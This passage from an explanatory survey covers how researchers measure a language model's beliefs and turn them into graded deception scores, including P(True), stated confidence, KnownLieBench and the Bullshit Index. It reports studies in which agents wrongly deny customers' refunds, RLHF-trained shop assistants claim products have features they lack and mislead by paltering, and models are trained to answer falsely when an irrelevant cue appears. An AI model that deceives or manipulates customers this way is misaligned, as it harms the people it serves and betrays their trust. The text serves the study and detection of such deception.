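The trivia-trained predictor ranked arithmetic questions very well but was poorly calibrated on them. It gave low scores to nearly all the missing-word questions, and its Brier score on them was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. More varied training helped on every task, including the maths problems.

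P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the predictor only on bare questions. Partial solutions to maths problems also raised P(IK), but wrong solutions raised it less than right ones, and solutions to other problems lowered it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could have answered correctly should therefore include in the prompt any documents the model had when it made the statement.

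### Verbalized confidence

Outsiders can get verbalized confidence from any model, because it requires no access to probabilities or internal activity. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level, which the model may write as a number such as 95%, a range such as 0.9 to 1.0, or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers usually assign each phrase a range, then convert every range to its midpoint. The idea comes from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), in which Lin, Hilton and Evans trained models to put into words their confidence on arithmetic problems. They also studied a score similar to P(True).

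Models use few of the values on a confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, but only 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95, and 85% of those answers were correct.

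A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the usual scale did for every model. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings still clustered near the top instead of spreading out over the new range. On odd scales such as 0 to 73, the models still tended to give round numbers. This suggests that the confidence a model reports depends partly on which numbers it usually writes.

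Small models' stated confidence clusters even more. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven of them 524 trivia questions. On average, they gave a confidence of 95% or more for 92% of their answers, and two never gave one below 50%. When the prompt instead asked for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, all of which had answered most questions correctly when asked for a number. This may be because the prompt told the models to rate "the answer above" and did not ask for an answer. A similar set of phrases worked reasonably well for Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google, when the prompt already contained its answer.

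When confidence scores cluster on a few values, there are few cut-offs to choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Getting above 98% required discarding 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between.

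If token probabilities are available, they can restore some of the lost detail. The model writes a number digit by digit, and each digit has a probability. Instead of taking the digits that the model happened to write, Merdjanovska and colleagues average over all the digits it might have written:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(x_1=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(x_2=d)$$

Here $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit. If a model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4 as the tens digit, and is certain to write 5 as the units digit, its score is 86 + 5 = 91, although it would usually write 95. On the film reviews, this scoring method gave 630 different values, and discarding 28.1% of the answers was enough to reach 98% accuracy.

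Several studies have found that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), for example, found this in both English and African languages. But on the four classification tasks that Merdjanovska and colleagues used, stated confidence did better, with an average AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.623 for the probability of the chosen label.

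Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, explain part of the disagreement. They took answers and stated confidences from five open-weight models on four sets of questions, and varied only the prompt used to measure each answer's length-normalised likelihood. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Likelihood scored 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question, but 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. So which measure does better can depend on the prompt used to measure likelihood.

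A written number is also text, and training can change it like any other text. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for accurate confidence:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

In this formula $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores about −0.90 at 0.95 confidence and −0.09 at 0.3. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The model had moved its usual numbers closer to its average accuracy without learning which of its answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the clustering. Reinforcement learning adjusts each possible number in proportion to how often the model writes it, so a model that hardly ever writes 0.3 gets almost no chance to learn when it should.

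### One question, three scores

The rodeo question shows how the three scores can disagree. Its P(IK) of 0.18 is real, but the other figures here are invented. Suppose the model answers "Texas" half the time and "Idaho", which is correct, 18% of the time. When asked about each answer, it gives these values of P(True):

| Answer | Answer likelihood | P(True) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
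| Idaho | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.126 |
| The other 48 states | 0.32 in total | 0.004 each | 0.001 |

If the model's judgements are consistent with one another, its chance of answering correctly is the average of P(True) over the answers it might give:

$$P(\mathrm{IK}\mid q)=\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,P(\mathrm{True}\mid q,a)$$

The products add up to about 0.18, which matches P(IK). A low P(IK) is therefore compatible with a high P(True) for "Idaho", since P(IK) measures the model's ability to answer the question and P(True) concerns a single answer. Like the models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, this model rarely produces the right answer but recognises it when shown it.

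If the model answers "Texas" and writes that it is 95% confident, this contradicts its P(True) of 0.10, because both numbers are about the same answer. The model may simply write 95% after most answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that overconfidence in words was worst in cases like this one, where accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread over several answers.

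If the model had told a user "Texas", the low P(IK) would suggest that it didn't know the answer, the written 95% would suggest that it was sincere, and the low P(True) would suggest that it disbelieved what it said. P(True) is the most direct evidence for a deception score because its input is the statement in question. The written number is harder to interpret because it may reflect how firmly the model would defend the answer rather than how likely it thinks the answer is to be true. But P(True) also relies on the model to evaluate itself honestly. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model that had learned to deceive might not do so, and they did not test for this.

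### Inner state or learned prediction

A stated confidence of 95% might depend on an internal signal of how well the model knows this particular answer. Or the model might have learned what kinds of answers tend to be correct, and judge its own answer as it would anyone else's. Good calibration does not show which explanation is right, because even a score that is the same for every answer can be well calibrated.

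Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use "introspection" only for self-reports that are accurate and caused by the state they describe. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring that the report depend on internal states that add something to the input, and that the model represent facts about its own processing, such as that it was guessing. In either case, a model asked whether its answer was correct has to do some predicting. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that it cannot work this out for itself, because that requires an outside source of truth.

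The best evidence for learned prediction comes from having models predict each other's accuracy. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the material. If Llama had private information about its own knowledge, it made no visible difference. Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a general skill that models can learn from records of their own or other models' past answers.

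Kim and Kang found signs that stated confidence depends on how an answer is worded. On trivia questions, a correct answer in its standard form got 0.11 more confidence than the same answer under another accepted name. A correct answer got only 0.06 more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs it got less. If stated confidence came from the model's memory of the fact, it should have varied less with the name and more with whether the answer was correct.

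The comparison between models has a weakness, however, because signs of one model's success also predict another's fairly well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that three models of similar size were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. The researchers trained classifiers on the models' internal activity and then tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity predicted its success better than another model's activity did, by around 5%, but on maths problems it had no advantage.

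Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Among questions that only one model got right, each model's P(IK) was on average 0.05 to 0.07 higher for the questions it got right than for those the other model did. These experiments are evidence that models contain some information about their own knowledge. But both used predictors that researchers had trained for the purpose, so they don't show that a model uses this information when it states its confidence as a number.

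In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied what produces the written number, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for its confidence. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal activity at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity from a question where the model's confidence had been low, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Using activity from a high-confidence question raised the number.

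Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to the question and answer as it stated its confidence. This made no more difference than blocking attention to an irrelevant position. The model had apparently evaluated the answer as soon as it finished reading it and retrieved the result later. The evaluation also involved more than token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. The researchers leave open whether this amounts to introspection in a stronger sense.

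Research on other kinds of self-report is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior, and one by Song and colleagues in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own sentence probabilities no better than those of other models. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers interfered with the internal activity of eight models, or only pretended to. The models' answers about the interference were uninformative, but in two models the stated confidence predicted slightly better than chance whether the answer was correct, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.59.

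Training can also make a model's self-reports accurate without targeting them. Atkinson and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as a Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with those preferences, but its descriptions of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. The second correlation later rose to 0.83, although the researchers had not trained the model to describe anything. The experiment concerned preferences, not confidence, but it shows that a model can act on information well before it can report it.

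The two readings are more compatible than they first seem. Kumaran and colleagues show that the confidence score depends on an evaluation inside the model, but that evaluation could be a learned judgement of how plausible the answer looks. Xiao and colleagues show that another model can usually make an equally good judgement. Only a small amount of information about facts seems to be specific to the model, and it shows up mainly where models differ. That information is what matters most for an accusation of deception, because a score that reflects only how hard a question is, or how plausible an answer looks, would be the same whether or not the model knows the truth.

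## Turning a yes-or-no deception label into a graded score

A belief score is only half of what an accusation of deception needs. The other half is what the model said, and a graded deception score compares the two. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Ask about the fact under a neutral prompt and record a belief score for each relevant answer.
2. Obtain the model's statement under the conditions of interest, such as an instruction to close a sale.
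3. Extract the claim that the statement makes.
4. Compute a score from the claim and the belief scores.

Many benchmarks already follow these steps but produce only a yes-or-no label. A recent example is KnownLieBench, from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). The model plays a customer-service agent whose company would profit from denying a customer something, such as a refund to their card. Before the conversation, the model reads the company's policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled to the refund. The conversation counts only if this answer is correct. The agent then receives a private business goal that favors the company, with no instruction to lie, and talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns. Afterwards, a judge model looks for false claims and must quote the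 agent's exact words.

The neutral question gives a yes-or-no result, which a graded score would replace with a number. Suppose two agents each wrongly deny a refund in four of eight conversations. One gave the customer's entitlement a belief score of 0.95, and the other gave it 0.60. Both scores count as a yes, so both agents have a deception rate of 50%. If each denial is instead weighted by the agent's belief score, the averages over the eight conversations are 0.475 and 0.30.

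*DecepEval* (2026) uses two versions of each of its 1,532 cases, one neutral and one that adds pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict, and reports how much the deception rate rises between them. The increase is a graded score for the model as a whole, but each response is still labeled as either deceptive or not.

Extracting the claim can itself introduce errors. In MASK, Ren and colleagues treat "some people say" as making no clear claim and "all scientific evidence indicates" as making one. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, the final result matched the automatic one in 86.4% of cases. A judge that misreads a sincere "yes" as a "no" makes a firmly held belief look like a lie, which can move a graded score from one end of the scale to the other.

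An evasive reply contains no claim, so it has no score. MASK counts evasion as not lying, but anyone averaging graded scores should leave evasive replies out and report how many there were. Otherwise, a model that rarely makes a claim will look sincere.

The neutral question also has to be about the claim the model later makes. KnownLieBench asks about the refund in advance, so it cannot establish whether an agent that invents a fee or a deadline knew it was false. For such claims, the benchmark checks how often they appear when the agent has no reason to mislead. If researchers cannot predict the claim, they have to extract it from the model's output and then ask about it in a new conversation.

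### Why belief needs a separate prompt

A prompt that leads a model to make a false statement can also distort the model's answer to a question about its beliefs. Suppose a prompt tells a model to sell a car with a faulty engine, and the researcher asks, in the same conversation, how likely it is that the engine is sound. A model that stays in the role may answer 90%. Its claim that the engine is sound then looks sincere, so a model that plays the role more thoroughly appears more honest.

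An instruction to lie can distort the score in the opposite direction. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) told three open-weight models to give false answers and to report how likely each answer was to be correct. A model may then report a low probability simply because it was told to write something false. The researchers therefore showed each answer to the same model in a new conversation, with the original question but without the instruction. On two of the three benchmarks, belief in the false answers usually rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27, so the instruction explained only part of the disbelief. However, the models could still see the answers, so they might have given an answer a low score only because it was badly argued.

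Measuring belief in a new conversation cannot establish what the model believed in the original one. Cooney and colleagues count an answer as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in the context where it gives the answer. They note that other researchers require only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context. Under this looser definition, a neutral belief score of 0.95 for Canberra is enough to make "Sydney" a lie. The score is only indirect evidence under the stricter definition, because a role-play prompt can make the model's belief in the original conversation differ from its neutral one. Measuring belief in both conversations helps, because if both scores for Canberra are high and the model still answers "Sydney", the answer is a lie under either definition.

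### Scoring a single statement

Let $b(x)$ be the belief score for answer $x$, with $s$ the answer the model stated and $t$ the true answer. There are two simple ways to score a false statement:

$$\text{disbelief}=1-b(s),\qquad \text{truth gap}=b(t)-b(s)$$

Disbelief measures how strongly the model rejects what it said, and the truth gap measures how much more it believes the truth than what it said. The table applies both measures to two models that give Sydney as the capital of Australia, using belief scores invented for illustration.

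| Case | Belief in Sydney | Belief in Canberra | Disbelief | Truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Lie | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The guessing model spreads the remaining 0.45 of its probability over other cities. Sydney is its most probable answer but is still more likely to be wrong than right, so disbelief is high, at 0.70. The truth gap is slightly below zero because the model withheld no answer that it rated as more probable. The truth gap therefore separates the two cases much more clearly than disbelief does.

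Disbelief is closer to Marsili's definition of lying. Any disbelief above 0.5 meets that definition, so a flat assertion of "Sydney" at 0.30 would count as a lie. Whether the guess should be called a lie may depend on the format. A model that answers "Sydney" when it could have written "probably Sydney" has overstated its confidence, but a quiz that requires a one-word answer doesn't allow that hedge.

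For a yes-or-no question, the choice between the scores hardly matters. If the two beliefs add up to 1, then $b(t)=1-b(s)$ and the truth gap of a false statement is twice the disbelief minus 1, so both scores rank statements in the same order. The rankings can differ only when there are more than two possible answers.

The truth gap fails when the model's own belief is wrong. Suppose a model gives Melbourne 0.90, Canberra 0.05 and Sydney 0.02, and answers "Sydney". It has said something it firmly disbelieves, but the truth gap is only 0.03. If it answers "Canberra" in order to mislead, it is in the position of Sartre's prisoner, whose lie turned out to be true, and the truth gap is exactly 0. Replacing the true answer with the one the model believes most avoids both problems:

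$$\text{best-answer gap}=\max_x b(x)-b(s)$$

This gives 0.88 for "Sydney", 0.85 for "Canberra", and 0 for the guess and 0.93 for the lie in the table. The researcher does not need to know the truth, but someone has to measure the model's belief in every plausible answer.

Asad and colleagues use disbelief as a deception signal. Their models report belief on a ten-step scale, and the researchers score each step at its midpoint, from 0.05 to 0.95, so disbelief cannot exceed 0.95. They also test other signals, including how far a model's commitment to an answer exceeds its belief in that answer.

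All these scores depend on which measure of belief they use. In the rodeo example, the model answered "Texas" with a likelihood of 0.50 and a P(True) of 0.10, while the correct answer, "Idaho", had a likelihood of 0.18 and a P(True) of 0.70. The truth gap for "Texas" is therefore −0.32 using likelihood and 0.60 using P(True). An accusation of lying is much stronger if both versions of the score are high, because the model then rated its own statement as probably false and was also likely to generate the correct answer.

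### The model's uncertainty and the researcher's

A disbelief of 0.70 can describe two very different situations. In one, every neutral prompt gives Sydney a belief score of about 0.30, and the model is unsure of the answer. In the other, the measurements conflict. The researcher concludes that there is a 70% chance that the model's belief in Sydney is 0.02 and a 30% chance that it is 0.95. The expected belief is

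$$0.7\times 0.02+0.3\times 0.95\approx 0.30$$

so the expected disbelief is again 0.70. But this model is not guessing. It is either lying outright or sincere, and the researcher does not know which.

Asking a model the same question 1,000 times instead of ten can give a more precise estimate of a belief score of 0.30, but it doesn't make the model any more certain. Repetition also doesn't remove errors that affect every run, such as those from a misleading prompt or a poorly calibrated score. Researchers should therefore report a graded score with the range of values it takes across wordings and belief measures, because an average of 0.30 could come from values as different as 0.02 and 0.95.

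The distinction between a model's degree of disbelief and a researcher's confidence also matters for safety claims. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope that lie detectors will be useful alongside other audit tools, and a strong hope that the detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They judge the strong hope to be well out of reach of current methods. The 95% in such a claim is the researcher's confidence in a conclusion about the model, which a disbelief of 0.95 for a single statement does not provide.

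### Scores for a whole model

Some published scores measure a model's behavior over many questions instead of judging each statement. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* because they doubt that models always answer harmless prompts honestly. If a model misleads people even under neutral conditions, its answers there are not a reliable record of what it believes.

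Their test is a logic puzzle about invented people. The prompt lists who can contact whom and gives rules for chaining contacts, and the model has to say whether one person can reach another. The puzzle contains everything needed to work out the answer, so the test doesn't depend on what the model remembers. The researchers compute two scores from the results.

The Deceptive Behavior Score is the probability that the model gets a complex question wrong but answers a simpler, related question correctly in the same conversation. The simple answer stands in for belief, on the theory that lying takes effort and easy questions bring out the truth. The Deceptive Intention Score measures whether errors lean in one direction. It compares equally difficult questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no":

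$$\rho=\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answer is yes})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answer is no})}$$

A model that is right on 90% of the "yes" questions and 45% of the "no" questions has a score of log 2, or about 0.69. The full versions of both scores also use logically reversed questions, which cancel out any general preference for the word "yes".

Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone is enough to show deception. A high behavior score may mean only that the model guesses on hard questions, and a high intention score may reflect a consistent mistake. They regard high values of both as strong evidence of deception. For most of the 16 models they tested, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder.

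But a shortcut could produce the same pattern. A model that loses track of long chains might assume that two people are connected whenever most of the links are there. It would answer the simple questions and the hard "yes" questions correctly but get the hard "no" questions wrong. Both scores would be high and would rise with difficulty, without the model ever disbelieving its answer.

Other graded scores are based on the listener's beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a judge model to estimate those beliefs after each turn and measures how far they are from the facts. It also describes having the judge rate each utterance's deceptiveness from 1 to 5. The distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts is useful for measuring harm, but an honestly mistaken speaker can raise it as much as a liar can.

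It can also miss a lie that nobody believes. In Marsili's example, Kermit knows there are cookies in the jar but tells Elmo there are none, even though he knows Elmo is certain there are some. Elmo's beliefs stay accurate, but Kermit has lied. Marsili concludes that a lie is wrong to the extent that the speaker disbelieves it, and that most lies are also wrong to the extent that they threaten to mislead the listener. A single number cannot capture both the speaker's disbelief and the risk of misleading the listener.

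### The Bullshit Index

The Bullshit Index, from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measures how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. For each of a set of statements, the researchers record the model's belief $p$ that the statement is true, from 0 to 1, and its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between them:

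$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, and $\mu_0$ is the average for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of the beliefs is $\sigma_p$, and $q$ is the share of statements the model claims are true. An index near 1 means the model's claims are only weakly related to its beliefs, which is the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described.

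The table uses ten invented statements to show how the index behaves. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to five of them and 0.1 to the other five. The last column gives the average probability it assigns to its own claims being false, where denying a statement counts as claiming the opposite.

| What the model does | Bullshit Index | Average disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the five it believes and denies the rest | 0 | 0.10 |
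| Also asserts four of the five it disbelieves | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Asserts all ten | Undefined | 0.50 |
| Denies the five it believes and asserts the rest | 0 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the model asserts nine statements with an average belief of 0.544 and denies one with a belief of 0.1. The standard deviation of the beliefs is 0.4, so

$$r=\frac{0.544-0.1}{0.4}\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1}\approx 0.33$$

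and the index is about 0.67. If the model asserts all ten statements, there are no denials from which to calculate $\mu_0$, and the index is undefined. A model that praises every product regardless of the facts is perhaps the clearest case of indifference to truth, and the index has no value for it.

The index is also 0 for a model that reverses every belief. This is intentional, since a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth. Liang and colleagues use the sign of the correlation to distinguish a sincere model (near +1) from one that lies systematically (near −1). The index therefore cannot serve as a deception score without that sign. It also applies only to a set of statements, whereas disbelief can be calculated for a single statement.

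Another difficulty arises when beliefs hardly vary. In an additional test, Liang and colleagues used only scenarios in which the prompt tells the assistant about a flaw, such as a fund's high risk, and checked whether it disclosed the flaw. The index was 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. But a model that has read the prompt should believe nearly all of these statements, which leaves little variation in belief for its disclosures to follow. The correlation could be close to zero even if the model disclosed most of the flaws. (The correlations that *Machine Bullshit* prints beside these values, −0.48 and −0.13, do not fit the formula. They look ten times too large.)

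### The Marketplace study

Liang and colleagues used the index to study RLHF in a simulated shop. A customer asks an assistant which of three products has a certain feature. The assistant has product data that the customer cannot see. The researchers set the data for the cheapest product to show that the feature was present, absent or not specified. This produced 3,600 scenarios. A judge model classified the assistant's statement about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain.

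The comparison covers two small models, Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of replies that claimed the product had the feature.

| Feature in the product data | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
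| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one example, the customer needs a microwave with a quick-start button, and the data don't show whether the cheapest one has it. Before RLHF, the assistant pointed this out. After RLHF, it said that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

When the feature was not specified, the assistant had no fact to contradict, so its claims were closer to bullshit than to lies. Its claims about absent features are better evidence of lying, because the prompt included the fact that the feature was missing. The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 over the original 1,200 scenarios.

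A score based on false claims would miss some of the harm. Liang and colleagues also estimated how much different kinds of misleading talk worsened customers' decisions. After RLHF, the most damaging kind was paltering, which means saying something literally true in order to mislead. Its estimated effect on how well the purchase served the customer went from −0.49 before RLHF to −0.89 after. A model can palter while believing every claim it makes, so its disbelief score may be close to zero.

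### Did the models still know the truth?

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. If so, the models knew the features were absent when they claimed the products had them. The increase in those false claims is well established, but the conclusion about belief depends on how the researchers measured belief. They asked the models whether a product had the feature, offered "1" for yes and "2" for no, and used the probability of the reply's first token as the belief score.

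The belief question had no "unknown" option, although the question about the assistant's claim did. When the product data don't specify a feature, a well-informed model has to divide its probability between two answers the data don't support. The result may depend on which number the model tends to choose, and RLHF could change that tendency without changing what the model knows about the product.

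Poor calibration need not distort the index. A correlation stays the same if all the beliefs shift by a constant or shrink by the same factor, so beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 would give the same results in the ten-statement example as 0.9 and 0.1. Ranking errors do distort it. Suppose a model asserts the five statements it believes and denies the other five, but the measurement swaps the belief scores of one statement from each group. The correlation falls to 0.6 and the index rises to 0.40, even though the model was honest. A noisier belief measure after RLHF could therefore explain part of the rise from 0.379 to 0.665.

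To argue that belief survived RLHF, Liang and colleagues plot how often the models made a positive claim at each level of measured belief. After RLHF, the models made positive claims much more often, especially when measured belief was low. This shows that their claims matched their measured beliefs less closely, but it does not show that the beliefs were still accurate.

Training can change a model's reported belief along with its answers. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a woman's name. With that cue, average belief in the false answers was 0.844 for a Gemma model and 0.866 for a Qwen model, so disbelief was only about 0.15. Training directly on false answers is a stronger intervention than rewarding a model for satisfied customers, but asking a neutral question doesn't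 help if training has changed the answer to that question too.

Liang and colleagues' explanation is still plausible, especially for absent features, where the model only had to read its prompt. The shop setting allows a direct check, because the truth is in the product data. Researchers could ask about the specified features under several neutral wordings, before and after RLHF, and calculate how well the belief scores separate present features from absent ones. If the AUROC stayed high while false claims became more common, the models had kept the information but stopped reporting it. If the AUROC fell, some of the apparent indifference to truth would be lost knowledge or a faulty measure of it.

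## Why preference training changes what the probabilities mean

Liang and colleagues measured belief with token probabilities before and after RLHF. Their comparison assumes that a probability of 0.9 means the same thing at both points. It may not, because pretraining favors a model whose probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, while preference training favors a model that writes responses people like.

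### Why base models are calibrated

A base model learns by predicting text that somebody has already written. Its loss on each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, so confident mistakes are expensive. Suppose that on a large group of questions a model gives its favorite answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is correct only 60% of the time. The part of its average loss that depends on this probability is

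$$-0.6\log 0.7-0.4\log 0.3\approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered the probability to 0.6 on all these questions and raised the other answers in proportion, the loss would fall to

$$-0.6\log 0.6-0.4\log 0.4\approx 0.673$$

The model could reduce its loss this way without learning any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same gap between 70% and 60% to explain why base models are calibrated. Training lowers the loss wherever it easily can, so it tends to remove such gaps. Their full argument depends on three claims, and they have completely proved only one of them.

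| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence, such as turning every 0.7 into 0.6, would lower its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining makes nearly all the adjustments that lower the loss and are easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| These adjustments are easy to learn if the model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer | Conjectured, with a proof that a small addition to the model could make them, but not that training would find it |

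A language model writes one token at a time, so it must represent in advance how likely it is to give each answer. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, it must lower the probability of several openings, such as "Paris" and "It's", before writing any of them. It can lower them by the right amount only if it has some estimate of where each opening leads. This estimate doesn't require information about whether Paris is correct.

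The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A base model's probabilities may therefore be least reliable on questions that people tend to get wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a shorter argument for a weaker kind of calibration. Let $A$ be the set of responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply the probability of everything in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The loss $L$ then changes at the rate

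$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1}=\hat p(A)-p(A)$$

where $\hat p(A)$ is the share of the model's own output that falls in $A$ and $p(A)$ is the share of the training text that does. If these are 0.70 and 0.60, the rate is 0.10, so making $s$ slightly smaller would lower the loss. The loss can be at a minimum only if the two shares are equal. This argument needs training to find only one very simple adjustment, but it shows agreement at only one threshold, whereas the ECE checks every level of confidence.

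A calibrated model can still be wrong often. Suppose the training text never mentions someone's birthday. The best a calibrated model can do is spread its probability over 365 dates, so any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors are not lies in any useful sense, because the model has no better answer to withhold.

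### Tests before and after preference training

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory in more than 650 evaluations of open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered school maths, competition maths, trivia and obscure facts. Each model saw five worked examples and then answered each question 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those 50 responses that gave the most common answer. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the maths problems, step-by-step reasoning.

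Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the models with further training were overconfident.

That comparison can't show which part of the further training was responsible, so the researchers also compared the base version of Mistral-7B with a version trained to follow instructions by imitating example responses, and with that second version after DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, because learning from examples uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. However, this is only one small model, and the theory does not rule out good calibration after preference training, though it gives no reason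 to expect it.

By contrast, base models that reasoned step by step before answering maths problems were underconfident. On school maths, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. Models with further training were also underconfident on school maths when they reasoned, but overconfident on competition maths.

The theory suggests this happens because a model usually can't tell, before it starts to reason, which answer it will reach. To check this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models were worst calibrated in the settings where these predictions were poor, mainly those with step-by-step reasoning. The check used only one model family and one set of maths problems, but it supports the part of the theory that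 is hardest to prove.

### How reward changes an answer's probability

RLHF usually balances two aims. The model should earn a high reward, but it should not drift too far from the model it started as, because the reward model may judge unfamiliar text badly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[r(q,a)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr)$$

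Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $r(q,a)$ is the reward for answer $a$ to question $q$. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form. Define

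$$\pi^*(a\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{r(q,a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\bigr)$$

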